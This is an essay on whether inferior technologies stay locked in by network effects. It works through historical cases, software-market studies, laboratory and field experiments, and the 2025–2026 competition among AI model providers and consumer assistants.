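VHS's victory over Betamax is a weaker example than its reputation suggests. Sony launched Betamax in 1975, a year before JVC launched VHS, and many people remember Betamax as having the sharper picture. Arthur used the contest to illustrate increasing returns. Video shops stocked more films for the system with more users, which drew new buyers to that system.

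Puffert cites research by Michael Cusumano and colleagues, who found that this feedback did occur, but only after VHS already had a strong lead. The feedback explains why Sony eventually gave up, but not how VHS got ahead. JVC had shared its design with several major manufacturers, which quickly built up production. Its larger cassette also ran longer than early Betamax cassettes, which could not hold a whole football game.

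Liebowitz and Margolis presented substantial evidence that Betamax was not the better system for ordinary consumers. Liebowitz later added that a larger cassette, like the one VHS used, allows a faster tape speed, and so a better picture, for any given playing time. VHS may therefore have had no disadvantage to overcome, and Betamax lost despite Sony's head start. VHS was eventually replaced by a new generation of equipment, the DVD. Manufacturers had agreed on a common DVD format from the outset, so buyers did not face another format war.

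Nobody can measure the overhead of the dominant nuclear reactor design, because its rivals never received equal development. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel. Engineers adapted the design from submarines during the Cold War, when demonstrating peaceful uses of nuclear power quickly mattered more than finding the most efficient technique. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that experience with the design then made it the rational choice for each new plant, although other designs might have been better with equal development. Even if he is right, a power company has to compare the designs as they are, and on that comparison the light-water reactor may not be inferior.

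Gasoline cars led for about a century before their lead began to shrink. In 1900 American manufacturers made more electric cars than gasoline ones. Gasoline cars soon pulled ahead, and they were better for most purposes because they went farther and refueled in minutes. Filling stations, mechanics and manufacturing experience then added to their lead. But by 2024 more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide were electric or plug-in hybrid.

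Electric car sales grew mainly because lithium-ion batteries, which manufacturers first produced for portable electronics, became much better and cheaper, and because governments introduced subsidies and emissions rules. Many early buyers could also charge at home, so they depended less on a new network of stations. Most cars on the road still burn gasoline or diesel, but the change in sales suggests that a technology can keep its lead for generations mainly because its rival is not yet good enough, then lose ground within a decade or two once the rival improves.

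### Software leaders and their successors

All these cases are famous, and an inferior technology that loses quickly seldom becomes a famous example of lock-in. Studies of many products avoid some of this bias. *Network Effects and the Microsoft Case*, by Liebowitz and Margolis, compares how often magazine reviewers named each software program the best with its market share. The paper disputes the US government's claim, in its antitrust case against Microsoft, that network effects protect incumbents.

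The leading spreadsheet program was displaced twice. Lotus released 1-2-3 in January 1983, and by October it was outselling VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet. Microsoft brought Excel to the PC in late 1987. Over the next ten years, 1-2-3 won only one of the many reviews that named a best program. Excel gained about eight percentage points of market share a year and overtook 1-2-3 after about five years. The two programs sold at similar prices throughout this period.

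Liebowitz and Margolis think 1-2-3 lasted that long because users expected it to catch up. Software products often overtake each other, so it made sense to wait for the next version instead of paying to switch. Users decided that Lotus had fallen behind for good only after two disappointing versions. *Major Markets*, a chapter of their book, adds that many businesses relied on macros, small programs inside their spreadsheets that a rival product might not run.

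Excel also benefited from the move from DOS to Windows. Lotus had built 1-2-3 for DOS and did not produce a Windows version until Windows was successful. Excel was the first Windows spreadsheet and part of the first office suite. Anyone moving to Windows had to change software anyway, so switching costs briefly protected 1-2-3 much less than before.

Excel's rise was fairly steady, though it should have accelerated as Excel overtook 1-2-3 if larger competitors grow proportionally faster. Liebowitz and Margolis take this as a sign that network effects were either weak in this market or more complicated than in the usual theory of tipping.

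They also found that Microsoft could not win with an inferior product. Microsoft Money failed to displace Quicken, the leading personal finance program, although it was cheaper and Microsoft owned the operating system. Internet Explorer was free but barely gained users until 1996, when reviewers judged it as good as Netscape's browser. But few people exchange personal finance files or care which browser their friends use, so neither market is a demanding test of network effects.

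### Nineteen high-technology markets

In *Does Quality Win?*, Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2009) studied 19 markets for personal computer products, mostly software, in the 1980s and 1990s. Two trained raters turned magazine reviews into quality scores from 2 to 10. The researchers measured the size of a product's network by adding up its market share over the previous three years, roughly the time between purchases. In the markets they describe in most detail, sales followed quality after two to four years.

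| Old leader | New leader | Year the new leader became better | Year it led in sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordStar | WordPerfect | 1985 | 1989 |
| Managing Your Money | Quicken | 1988 | 1990 |
| Lotus 1-2-3 | Excel | 1989 | 1993 |
| WordPerfect | Word | 1991 | 1993 |

Across all the markets, Tellis and colleagues counted 34 times when one product overtook another in market share. In 30 of them, the overtaking product already had the higher quality score or gained it that year. A larger gap in quality made overtaking more likely, but the relative size of the two networks had no statistically clear effect. New leaders took four or five years to emerge in markets where people share files, such as word processing and spreadsheets, but less than three in browsers and personal finance software. Network effects therefore seem to have delayed better products without stopping them.

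The study's best-known figure, an average of 3.8 years as market leader, is too low. For nearly every market, Tellis and colleagues divided the number of years of data by the number of leaders, so Excel's time as leader is cut off in 1998, when their data end. The average also omits microprocessors and Mac spreadsheets, where the leader apparently never changed in 18 and 10 years of data. Including those two markets raises the average to about five years, which still leaves out any time the final leader in each market had after the data end.

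The choice of markets also matters, because Tellis and colleagues treated PC and Mac products as separate markets, which excludes the contest between Microsoft's and Apple's operating systems. Ratchford (*Quality May Not Win*, 2009) expects network effects to be strongest in that contest, because software developers write for the system with the most users. He notes that Microsoft's DOS and Windows had led for more than 25 years without being demonstrably better than the alternatives. Tellis and colleagues do count the move from DOS to Windows as a change of leader, but Microsoft owned both, and Windows was compatible with DOS.

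Ratchford also points out that companies probably launched only the products they expected to overcome any network effects. If a better program never reached the market because its maker thought the incumbent unbeatable, it is missing from the data. The programs that did launch often had help overcoming these effects. Microsoft made Excel compatible with 1-2-3, and computer makers sold machines with some programs already installed.

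It is also unclear how well the scores separate quality from success. In Tellis and colleagues' rating guide, a product could earn the top score for being called a "market leader" or for having a good chance of "establishing a new standard". Tellis and colleagues checked whether high market share led to better scores the following year, and it did not. But reviewers may have been good at predicting which product would win. Peter Rossi, in a commentary published with Ratchford's, compares this to a weather forecast, which comes before the weather without causing it.

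Rossi adds that in one of the study's main regressions, the coefficient for network size is nearly twice the one for quality. Tellis and colleagues replied that the two variables have different scales. After they adjusted for this, the effect was 0.345 for quality and 0.197 for network size. In their other main regression, the figures were 0.394 and 0.028, so the importance of network size depends heavily on the model.

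In *Why Quality May Not Always Win*, Gretz and Basuroy (2013) repeated the analysis for American video games from 1995 to 2007. Both quality and network size again affected market share, but the strength of these effects varied over the life of a product generation.

### What made the difference

The better explanation for which technologies lasted is how many people had to switch together, and whether anyone could organize or pay for the switch. The size of the overhead does not explain it, since British coal wagons survived an overhead of roughly half, while WordPerfect lost its lead two years after reviewers began to prefer Word.

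With both Britain's coal wagons and the South's railway gauge, many separate owners would have gained little by changing alone. The southern railroads had a cartel that could set a date for them all to switch, and each railroad kept its share of the benefit. In Britain, the railways would have had to compensate the mines for a change that mainly benefited the railways, and nobody had authority over both until the state took them over.

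Farmers face a similar problem on a smaller scale. Some control pests with predatory insects instead of chemicals, but pesticide drifting from neighboring fields can make this impossible. All the farmers in an area may have to switch at once, and persuading them is often too expensive. Puffert reports that Cowan and Philip Gunby found that new pests and resistance to pesticides have sometimes disrupted this reliance on chemicals by making them less effective, so no rival method had to improve.

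Software users could switch one at a time, because the new program could usually read their old files. The challengers also had owners who could wait for a return on their investment. Jennifer Brown and John Morgan, in another commentary on the 19-market study, note that Microsoft used money from its other products to turn weak programs into strong ones. Stephenson's gauge had many independent users and no such challenger, and its overhead was too small to justify the cost of organizing a change.

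Governments helped replace the coal wagons and weaken the gasoline car's lead, but they had also written the rules that protected the wagons, and they had hurried the light-water reactor into use.

None of the software studies shows how large the fallen leaders' overhead was. A score of 7 against 10 in a magazine review doesn't mean that a program was worth 30% less to its users. Users also thought this overhead might disappear with the next version, which gave 1-2-3 several extra years. They might not be as patient with an incumbent whose overhead everyone knows is permanent.

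## What happens in experiments when a better rival faces an established one?

Each software market in the last section ran only once, and nobody could measure how inferior the displaced leaders were. In a laboratory, researchers can set the incumbent's overhead and the length of its head start, then rerun the market with different people. Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, used laboratory experiments because economists had found so few modern examples of lock-in beyond the keyboard and the contest between VHS and Betamax.

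### Markets of four players

Hossain and Morgan divided 80 people into groups of four, each with two players of one type and two of another, like two buyers and two sellers. In every period, each player chose platform A or B. They earned more when players of the other type chose the same platform and less when the other player of their own type did. Each market lasted 15 periods, and only one platform, usually the inferior one, was open for the first five.

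Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, reproduce the payoffs. In one version A is the better platform, and players earn the following after paying for access:

| Who else is on the platform | Payoff on A | Payoff on B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody of the opposite type | 1 | 1 |
| One player of the opposite type | 7 | 5 |
| One player of each type | 4 | 2 |
| Both players of the opposite type | 10 | 8 |
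| Everyone | 9 | 7 |

If everyone is on B, each player earns 7 instead of the 9 available on A, an overhead of 22%. If just one player leaves, that player earns 1, so nobody gains by leaving on their own. In theory, everyone could stay on B even if its payoff fell almost to 1, an overhead of nearly 89%. In a second version, the inferior platform has an overhead of 11% and a lower access fee.

Players did not stay on the inferior platform in either version. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?*, quotes the main result that in sixty markets they "never got stuck on the inferior platform". A better platform that arrived late and charged a higher fee took four periods to reach 90% of the market, according to HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked. When the better platform came first, the inferior newcomer attracted some users for only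 two periods. Hossain and Morgan concluded that lock-in to a worse product is mainly a theorist's worry and seldom a problem in real markets.

The payoffs help explain why players escaped so easily. A player who thinks each of the others is equally likely to choose either platform would expect to earn 5.4 on A and 3.9 on B. When Heggedal and Helland repeated the experiment, 60–65% of players chose the better platform as soon as they could. Five periods of monopoly had given them little reason to expect the others to stay, because nobody had been free to leave. In Halaburda and colleagues' model, by contrast, everyone initially expects the others to choose the incumbent.

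In *Competing Matchmakers*, Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011) found that markets went to the more efficient platform even when the payoffs would have allowed both to survive. When the platforms suited different users and neither was better overall, both often survived.

### A payoff that should not matter

The one exception in the 2011 experiments was a set of payoffs with which the better platform's share stayed at around 50–60%. The usual explanation would be risk, because the inferior platform in those markets was the safer choice for someone unsure what the others would do. Heggedal and Helland tested this explanation with 108 students at a Norwegian business school.

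Of these students, 48 played with Hossain and Morgan's original payoffs. After some early trouble, the better platform's share stayed above 80% from period 8 onward, excluding periods when only the inferior platform was open. The other 60 played with one payoff raised. In the table above, a player who shared B with both players of the opposite type and no competitor earned 19 instead of 8. The second version of the game had a similar change.

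In standard theory, this change makes no difference. A player in that position already prefers B, because moving to A would mean joining a competitor with no customers. The position also shouldn't last, since the competitor would earn 7 by returning to B but only 1 by staying on A. The risk explanation doesn't apply either, because A is still slightly safer for someone who expects the others to choose at random, with an average payoff of 5.4 against 5.3 for B.

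Yet the better platform's share was below 30% over the last ten periods in these markets. The table gives its average share in each session's final market, counting only the periods when players had a choice.

| Platform with the head start | Original payoffs | One payoff raised |
|---|---|---|
| Inferior, higher fee | 93% | 24% |
| Inferior, lower fee | 98% | 33% |
| Superior, lower fee | 99% | 51% |

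Heggedal and Helland compared two ways in which players might learn. Players might choose the best response to how the others had behaved so far, or repeat whatever had paid them well. The students' choices followed their own past payoffs, while the best response explained very little. When three players are on B, one earns 19 and the other two earn 2 each. A player who has earned 19 there is tempted to go back, although all four would earn 9 by meeting on A. Heggedal and Helland compare the raised payoff to high profits, such as those of the only seller on a platform.

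The inferior platform's large share did not reflect lock-in, though. With the raised payoff, 27% of players changed platform from one period to the next in the final market, compared with 4% under the original payoffs. The four players rarely, if ever, all settled on the inferior platform.

The head start also had an effect, contrary to Hossain and Morgan's conclusion. Heggedal and Helland estimate that an inferior incumbent made players 11 percentage points less likely to choose the better platform when one payoff was raised. With the original payoffs, the estimate was 9 points, but the evidence was weaker. Both effects are much smaller than the effect of raising the payoff.

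### Reluctance to move first

In these four-person markets, a player who moved too early could go back in the next period. Heggedal and colleagues later tested Farrell and Saloner's model in 1,913 two-player games where every move was permanent. Each player had a private number that measured how much they liked the new platform.

Players with numbers above 7 would gain by moving even if the other player stayed, and 92% of them moved first. When the experimenters halved the payoff from moving alone, only 71% of players with equally high numbers moved first, although the model predicts nearly all should. Those who waited were too cautious, because players with middling numbers followed a leader about 90% of the time. Among players who should have led in the halved version, those who waited earned 1.6 points less on average. For comparison, when both players stayed, each got 7 points.

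In one session, 20 players could announce which platform they preferred before choosing. The announcements were not binding, but pairs who announced the same preference nearly always ended up on that platform. A better rival may therefore benefit when users can find out that others also want to move.

### What small groups leave out

The four players had an easier task than users of a real network. They knew every payoff, so they knew which platform was better and that the others knew it too. Each player was also a quarter of the market, so one player's move changed what everyone else earned, whereas one person leaving a network of millions barely affects the rest. The players also had no files to convert or habits to unlearn.

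The laboratory setting also made coordination harder than it often is in practice. Heggedal and Helland did not let their students communicate, and no platform owner could pay them to switch. Real users can read reviews and watch what large customers do, and they can often use two products at once.

The experiments are good evidence that people don't automatically stay with an inferior product just because none of them would gain by switching alone. They don't establish how much overhead an incumbent could have and still survive in a large market, especially if people are unsure which product is better.

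### Popularity and quality

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, studied choices among products of uncertain quality. They invited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs, and the researchers used that group's downloads to measure quality. The rest could also see how many earlier participants had downloaded each song.

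The researchers divided this second group among eight "worlds" that all started with zero downloads. Participants saw only the counts from their own world, so the experiment ran the same market eight times. Popular songs became more popular than they did among people choosing independently, and a song's success varied from world to world. Both effects were stronger in another experiment that listed the songs by popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the others.

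These results resemble Arthur's model, in which early luck can determine the winner. But van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalyzed the downloads and found that the effect of early luck was fading. In the first experiment, the rank correlation between popularity and quality averaged 0.63 over the first half of the downloads and 0.78 over the second half, close to the 0.79 or so that independent choices would have produced. With the songs listed by popularity, the average rose from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with 0.75 for independent choices, though the correlation fell in one of the eight worlds.

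Van de Rijt explains that an inferior option can keep its lead only if newcomers choose it at least as often as earlier people did. If it has 93% of past choices but only half of newcomers choose it, its share must fall. The next newcomers then see a smaller lead and have less reason to follow it.

Van de Rijt tested whether a better option can overtake an established one by having 5,068 people choose between two pictures, songs or ideas in each of seven pairs. Without information about other people's choices, 31–41% preferred the less popular option in each pair. Other participants saw false counts that gave this option about 93% of earlier choices. The first hundred of them chose it about half the time, and later ones chose it less often. In all seven pairs, the option that most people had preferred without the counts eventually took the lead.

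The result changed when popularity limited what people could choose. In another version, participants saw only the options that two randomly selected predecessors had chosen. If both predecessors had chosen the same option, the participant got that one automatically. Let p be the inferior option's share of past choices and q the chance that someone offered both options picks it. The chance that the next person ends up with it is

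p² + 2p(1 − p)q.

This is greater than p whenever q is above one half. At p = 93%, only 13% of newcomers have a choice, so a slight majority of them is enough to preserve the lead. In two of the seven cases, 54% and 55% of participants with a choice picked the inferior option, and it locked in.

None of these songs or pictures became more useful when other people chose it. Van de Rijt accepts that technologies with increasing returns may be different, because leaving the majority then puts people at a real disadvantage.

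### Searching with Google or Bing

Lack of exposure to alternatives also seems to protect Google, which has about 90% of the world's web searches. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, recruited American desktop users who installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The final sample had 1,461 people, and 96% of participants had used Google for most of their searches. The researchers randomly assigned Google users to different offers, including these three:

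| Offer to Google users | What they did |
|---|---|
| A free choice, with help in changing the default search engine | 1.2% chose Bing |
| $10 to use Bing for two days, with no reminder afterward | 81% accepted; of those who switched, 60% were using Bing after two weeks and 46% after two months |
| $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then a free choice | 33% of those who switched kept Bing |

Almost nobody chose Bing without having tried it, but a third of those who had used it for two weeks kept it. Of the people who actively decided to keep it, 66% said it was better than they had expected. Inattention also mattered. Among people who kept using Bing after the two-day offer, 42% said they had forgotten to change back or couldn't be bothered, while 38% preferred it.

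Most participants preferred Google to Bing, some strongly, so Google is not clearly an inferior incumbent. Paying people $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised its market share to 31%, while paying them $25 raised it only to 74%. Using a model based on these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that switching costs are negligible but that 34% of users never pay attention to which search engine they use. In their model, if everyone paid attention, knew the quality of both search engines and could switch freely, Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24%, leaving Google with about three quarters of the market.

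The researchers also tested how people react to lower quality. The browser extension reversed the order of the ordinary results on each page for some of the participants they had paid to use Bing. These participants rated Bing's quality lower, but its market share fell by only an estimated 3.4 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. The true effect could be as large as 9 points. If Google users are similarly tolerant, Google could bear a noticeable overhead without losing many of them.

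Increasing returns to data seem to explain little of Google's lead. Search engines can learn from what users click on, but Bing's records suggest that each additional search helps less than the one before. With all of Google's data, the share of Bing's results that users click on would rise only from 23.5% to 24.8%. Allcott and colleagues call this estimate more speculative than the rest of their findings. It also leaves out other sources of increasing returns, such as the fixed cost of indexing the web.

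A better search engine may therefore need trial users more than data. In the model, asking people to choose a search engine when they first install Chrome raises Bing's share by just 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default at first and asking people to choose later lowers Google's share by 15 points and leaves consumers about as well off overall. But the participants took online surveys for money and were more educated than average, and the experiment did not cover phones, where switching may be harder.

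### Platforms that users wish did not exist

People can change search engines one at a time, but someone who leaves a social network alone loses contact with everyone who stays. To measure how much this matters to American college students, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 of them how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers would later make random offers based on their answers.

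The researchers then asked how much money a student would need to quit if other participants on campus were also asked to quit, and finally what it would be worth to the student for all of them to quit together. Their policy paper *Product market traps in social media* (2026) gives current users' average answers.

| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
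| Quitting when others are also asked to quit | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participants on campus quitting together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user was therefore $79 better off quitting with everyone else than quitting alone, and the average Instagram user was $53 better off. Ordinary network effects can't fully explain this, because losing contacts makes a platform less valuable but doesn't make people want it gone. Bursztyn and colleagues argue that a growing platform also makes life worse for people who are not on it. Among users who wished their platform didn't exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. Most students who didn't use these platforms would also have paid for everyone else to stop using them.

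Not all users felt trapped. Judging by their answers about money, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have been better off if everyone quit. When the researchers asked directly, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without the platform. TikTok looks like the bigger trap by the first measure and Instagram by the second, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Only 5% of students wanted a world without Maps, an app with no social side that the researchers included for comparison.

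College students may depend on these platforms more than other people do, and four weeks without one is different from losing it permanently. Still, this is the clearest experimental evidence that a network can keep users who think they would be better off without it. It is less direct evidence about competition, because the researchers offered students no better platform to join. A whole group of friends might leave together for a rival they liked more, though people left out could then have a new reason to worry about missing out.

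## Have early leaders in the AI market kept their positions?

Direct network effects are weak in AI because an assistant answers questions about equally well whether one person uses it or a billion do. A student who leaves Instagram without her friends loses touch with them, whereas someone who switches from ChatGPT to another assistant loses very little contact with other people. An early leader in AI therefore needs some other protection, such as low unit costs, data from its users or the trouble of switching.

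Consumers mostly use chat apps such as ChatGPT, often for free. Developers write programs that send requests to a model through a software interface called an API. They pay by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Companies buy tokens too, but they also connect models to their own files and procedures, which makes it harder to switch providers.

### Sources of increasing returns

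The clearest source of increasing returns is the cost of training. Firms run thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months to produce one leading model (Nagle and Yue, 2025, *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*). Suppose training costs $1 billion and answering requests costs $1 per million tokens. A firm that sells a quadrillion tokens breaks even at $2 per million, while one that sells a tenth as many has to charge $11.

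High training costs keep newcomers out. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one account. The number of firms there with closed models, which only the creator and its partners can run, stayed at ten from April to December 2025. But high training costs don't protect those ten firms from each other.

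User data could also help a leader, because developers use people's ratings of answers in the later stages of training. The evidence suggests this advantage is small. OpenAI had by far the best-known assistant, and its GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each led a combined index of benchmark tests for about a year. From around April 2024, Anthropic and Google also took turns in first place, despite having fewer users. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check an answer, so training there depends less on users' ratings.

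Stored memory is a switching cost rather than a source of better models. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations, or that a company has connected to its records, is more useful at first than a new one. Dubach argues in *AI Models Are the New Rebar* that the only important lock-in for developers comes from custom models, which a supplier has trained further on a customer's examples. Customers can't move these models to another supplier, but Dubach thinks only a small fraction of deployments use them.

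Fradkin (2025) suggests in *Demand for LLMs* that demand for some models may also persist because developers depend on tools that work best with one model. However, users of Cline and Roo Code, two coding tools in Fradkin's data, split their work among models from several companies.

Chips and their software probably have the strongest lock-in, but it mainly benefits the chipmaker. Programmers have written much of the world's AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's system for running programs on its chips, and adapting that software to other chips takes work. Large AI firms have the resources to do it. Anthropic, for example, uses Amazon's chips for some of its training. A leader might also gain from using AI to improve AI, which could matter more than all the other advantages.

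### What erodes a lead

Distillation lets a rival benefit from a leader's work. The rival sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It pays for the answers and a cheaper round of training, but not for the leader's original research. The leader can try to detect and block customers who do this, but it still has to show its answers to the customers it serves.

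Open models also erode a lead, because their creators publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, and any company with suitable computers can then run the models. A supplier that hosts an open model has no training costs to recover, so in the example above it could break even at $1 per million tokens. Demirer and colleagues counted 90 companies running models for customers by December 2025, up from 27 about a year earlier, and more than 20 of them offered some of the same open models. But somebody still has to pay for the training, and if open models earn too little, their creators may stop releasing them.

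Nagle and Yue found that open models usually matched a new closed model's benchmark scores within months. According to MIT Sloan's summary of their research, the delay was 13 weeks, down from 27 a year earlier. On average, open models achieved 89.6% of closed models' performance. These figures don't show how much of the catching up came from distillation rather than the followers' own research.

Common interfaces make it easier for developers to switch to a better model. On OpenRouter, they can change models without opening a new account or rewriting much code. In *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, Asplund (2026) describes routing between models as core AI infrastructure, with separate services for companies that want to keep the routing behind their own firewalls.

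Falling costs also reduce the value of an early investment. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models. At those rates, an incumbent that leaves its price unchanged for a year could face rivals charging 36–47% less.

### How long developers stay with a leader

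On OpenRouter, first place has changed hands often.

| Period | Leaders by tokens |
|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Anthropic, with up to 50% |
| Mid-2025 | Google, with just over 40% |
| Late 2025 | xAI, after its coding model Grok Code Fast 1 |
| July 2026 | Five Chinese companies, with the top five models |
| November 2026 | DeepSeek, with about 38% from its two most popular models |

The 2025 rows come from Demirer and colleagues. The July ranking comes from Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), and the November share is calculated from token counts in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

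Individual models kept their lead for even less time. Demirer and colleagues found that a leading model typically stayed on top for only a few months. The ten most popular models of December 2025 accounted for about 60% of tokens that month, up from about 30% in September, and none of them had existed in February.

However, a firm can keep its customers as they move from one of its models to the next, and such moves do no harm to a firm with costly values. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's and Google's main models hardly changed. Anthropic's models held first place among programmers, each replacing the last, until Grok Code Fast 1 arrived.

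Token counts also make the leaders look less secure than they are, because cheap models can process many tokens for little money. Radar Digital's *Google surpasses Anthropic on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026* (2026) reports that Google took 51.5% of the two companies' combined sales on OpenRouter after launching Gemini 4 Neon. Customers there had therefore spent more on Anthropic's models than on Google's for most of the year, though Anthropic was far behind the Chinese companies in tokens. Even so, Google's share of the combined sales rose by more than ten percentage points in one week.

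Developers don't always switch to a model that scores higher and costs less. In April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens, compared with $1.25 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without its reasoning mode, Claude scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark, while Gemini scored 72.9%. Yet Fradkin found that developers on OpenRouter used Claude more. This is weak evidence of lasting protection, because Gemini was only weeks old and Google had restricted access at first. By the middle of the year, Google had overtaken Anthropic in token usage.

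OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. Nagle and Yue estimate that it handled just under 1% of paid language-model use in 2025, and its customers are disproportionately startups and programmers. Its data leave out consumer apps and tokens that customers buy directly from AI firms. OpenRouter exists to make switching easy, so leaders elsewhere are probably somewhat safer.

### Why buyers paid more for closed models

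In 2025, open models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores, according to a 2026 paper by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Yet open models' share of OpenRouter tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Nagle and Yue found that many customers used a closed model when an open one was cheaper and scored better on benchmarks. They calculate that moving these customers to the better open models would have reduced average prices by over 70%.

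Nagle and Yue could not separate lock-in from other possible explanations. If lock-in were the whole explanation, leaders could survive an enormous overhead.

| Explanation | Why a buyer might pay more | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Lock-in | The buyer would have to rewrite and retest its instructions and tools | Existing customers pay the premium, but new ones choose open models |
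| Unmeasured quality | The closed model is more reliable or writes better | Buyers prefer its answers without knowing which model wrote them |
| Trust | The buyer worries about privacy, support or foreign suppliers | Buyers pay more for the same open model from a supplier they trust |
| Poor information | The buyer has never tried the open model | Buyers whom researchers pay to try it keep using it |

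Trust may protect a costly incumbent, and a firm might earn it by holding certain values. For example, a firm that handles data honestly could earn trust that helps it recover part of its overhead. Unmeasured quality gives the incumbent no protection, because it only means that the product is better than the benchmarks indicate.

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) estimated how customers responded to price changes between August 2025 and February 2026. When one product's price changed, demand for another product responded about 15 times more strongly if both were closed or both were open than if one was closed and the other open. Buyers therefore treated open and closed models almost as separate markets. Because switching is easy on OpenRouter, the work of connecting to a new supplier can't explain this, but any of the four explanations in the table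 could.

Blind comparisons can measure the quality of answers separately from brand loyalty and lock-in. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) used votes from LMArena, a website where people compare two answers before learning which models wrote them. Voters tended to prefer models with high benchmark scores, but they also cared about tone, formatting and ease of reading. However, a vote on one answer is a poor test of reliability over a long task, and LMArena's visitors may differ from business customers.

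Caoui also mentions that OpenAI brought back its older model GPT-4o after releasing the more capable GPT-5, because some users preferred the older model's style. OpenAI offered both models in the same app, so the cost or effort of switching suppliers can't explain this preference.

Open models' share of tokens rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the last full week of November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026). Software agents, programs that call a model many times to finish a task, accounted for much of the growth. OpenRouter says that few companies had models capable of such work in early 2026, and that open models then became good enough. This suggests that insufficient quality, rather than lock-in, had held open models back in at least one important use.

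Most of the change came from new work, however. Total weekly tokens rose from 5.4 trillion to 250 trillion, so closed models processed about fifteen times as many tokens as a year earlier, even though their share fell from 69% to 22%. Existing customers may have stayed with closed models while new projects went to open ones. Lock-in would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if the new work could be done with less capable models.

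Closed models still accounted for nearly three quarters of spending in late 2026, and the average closed token cost roughly ten times as much as the average open one. Part of this gap exists because the models are used for different kinds of work. Agents repeatedly send the same text back to a model, and suppliers charge much less for text they have already stored. The 84% fall in OpenRouter's average price per token during 2026 therefore overstates how much competition lowered prices.

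### Companies

Data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service show that companies experiment with several models but settle on one. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. Most of these firms still used a single model for over 90% of their work, so working with several models divided the market less than the number of models per firm suggests.

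Nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, so many of these firms were choosing between two OpenAI models. Their concentration on one is weak evidence of whether they would stay with OpenAI if a rival offered something better. The mix of models in coding tools such as Cline doesn't contradict the Azure results, since users of the same tool can each prefer a different model.

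American companies have adopted Chinese open models quickly. Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增* reports that Chinese models processed about 58% of US companies' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, in July 2026. That was three times their share in mid-January. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, describes a similar shift at Vercel, another routing service, where open models processed 56% of tokens in August 2026. Companies that use routing services are the most willing to switch. Yicai Global also notes that Chinese firms have had trouble turning this traffic into revenue.

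The growth of the market limits how much existing customers can protect a leader. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that businesses spent $177 billion on deploying AI in 2026, more than four times as much as the year before. If every customer had spent the same amount with the same supplier as in 2025, that spending would have been less than a quarter of the 2026 market. Suppliers had to compete for the rest, though a company's existing supplier has an advantage when the company expands its use of AI. Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic, but the estimate of total spending doesn't depend on which supplier wins.

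### Consumer assistants

ChatGPT has led among consumers since it launched in 2022, but its share has fallen, as Hale reported in June 2026 in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*. The figures below are the research company Sensor Tower's estimates for May, taken from Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026).

| Assistant | Monthly users | Share |
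|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.1 billion | 46.4% |
| Google's Gemini | 662 million | 27.7% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 245 million | 10.3% |

ChatGPT seems much stronger when measured by visits. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate that it received about 61 billion of the 76 billion visits to six assistants' websites and apps in September 2026.

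The two estimates may both be right. Sensor Tower calculates shares from the number of users each assistant has, so it probably counts someone who uses two assistants once for each. If many people use ChatGPT every day and try Gemini once a month, ChatGPT can have less than half of the users but most of the visits. Its share of users can also fall without anyone leaving if its rivals gain users faster. However, the estimates come from different companies and months, and a count of website and app visits could miss people who use Gemini inside other Google products.

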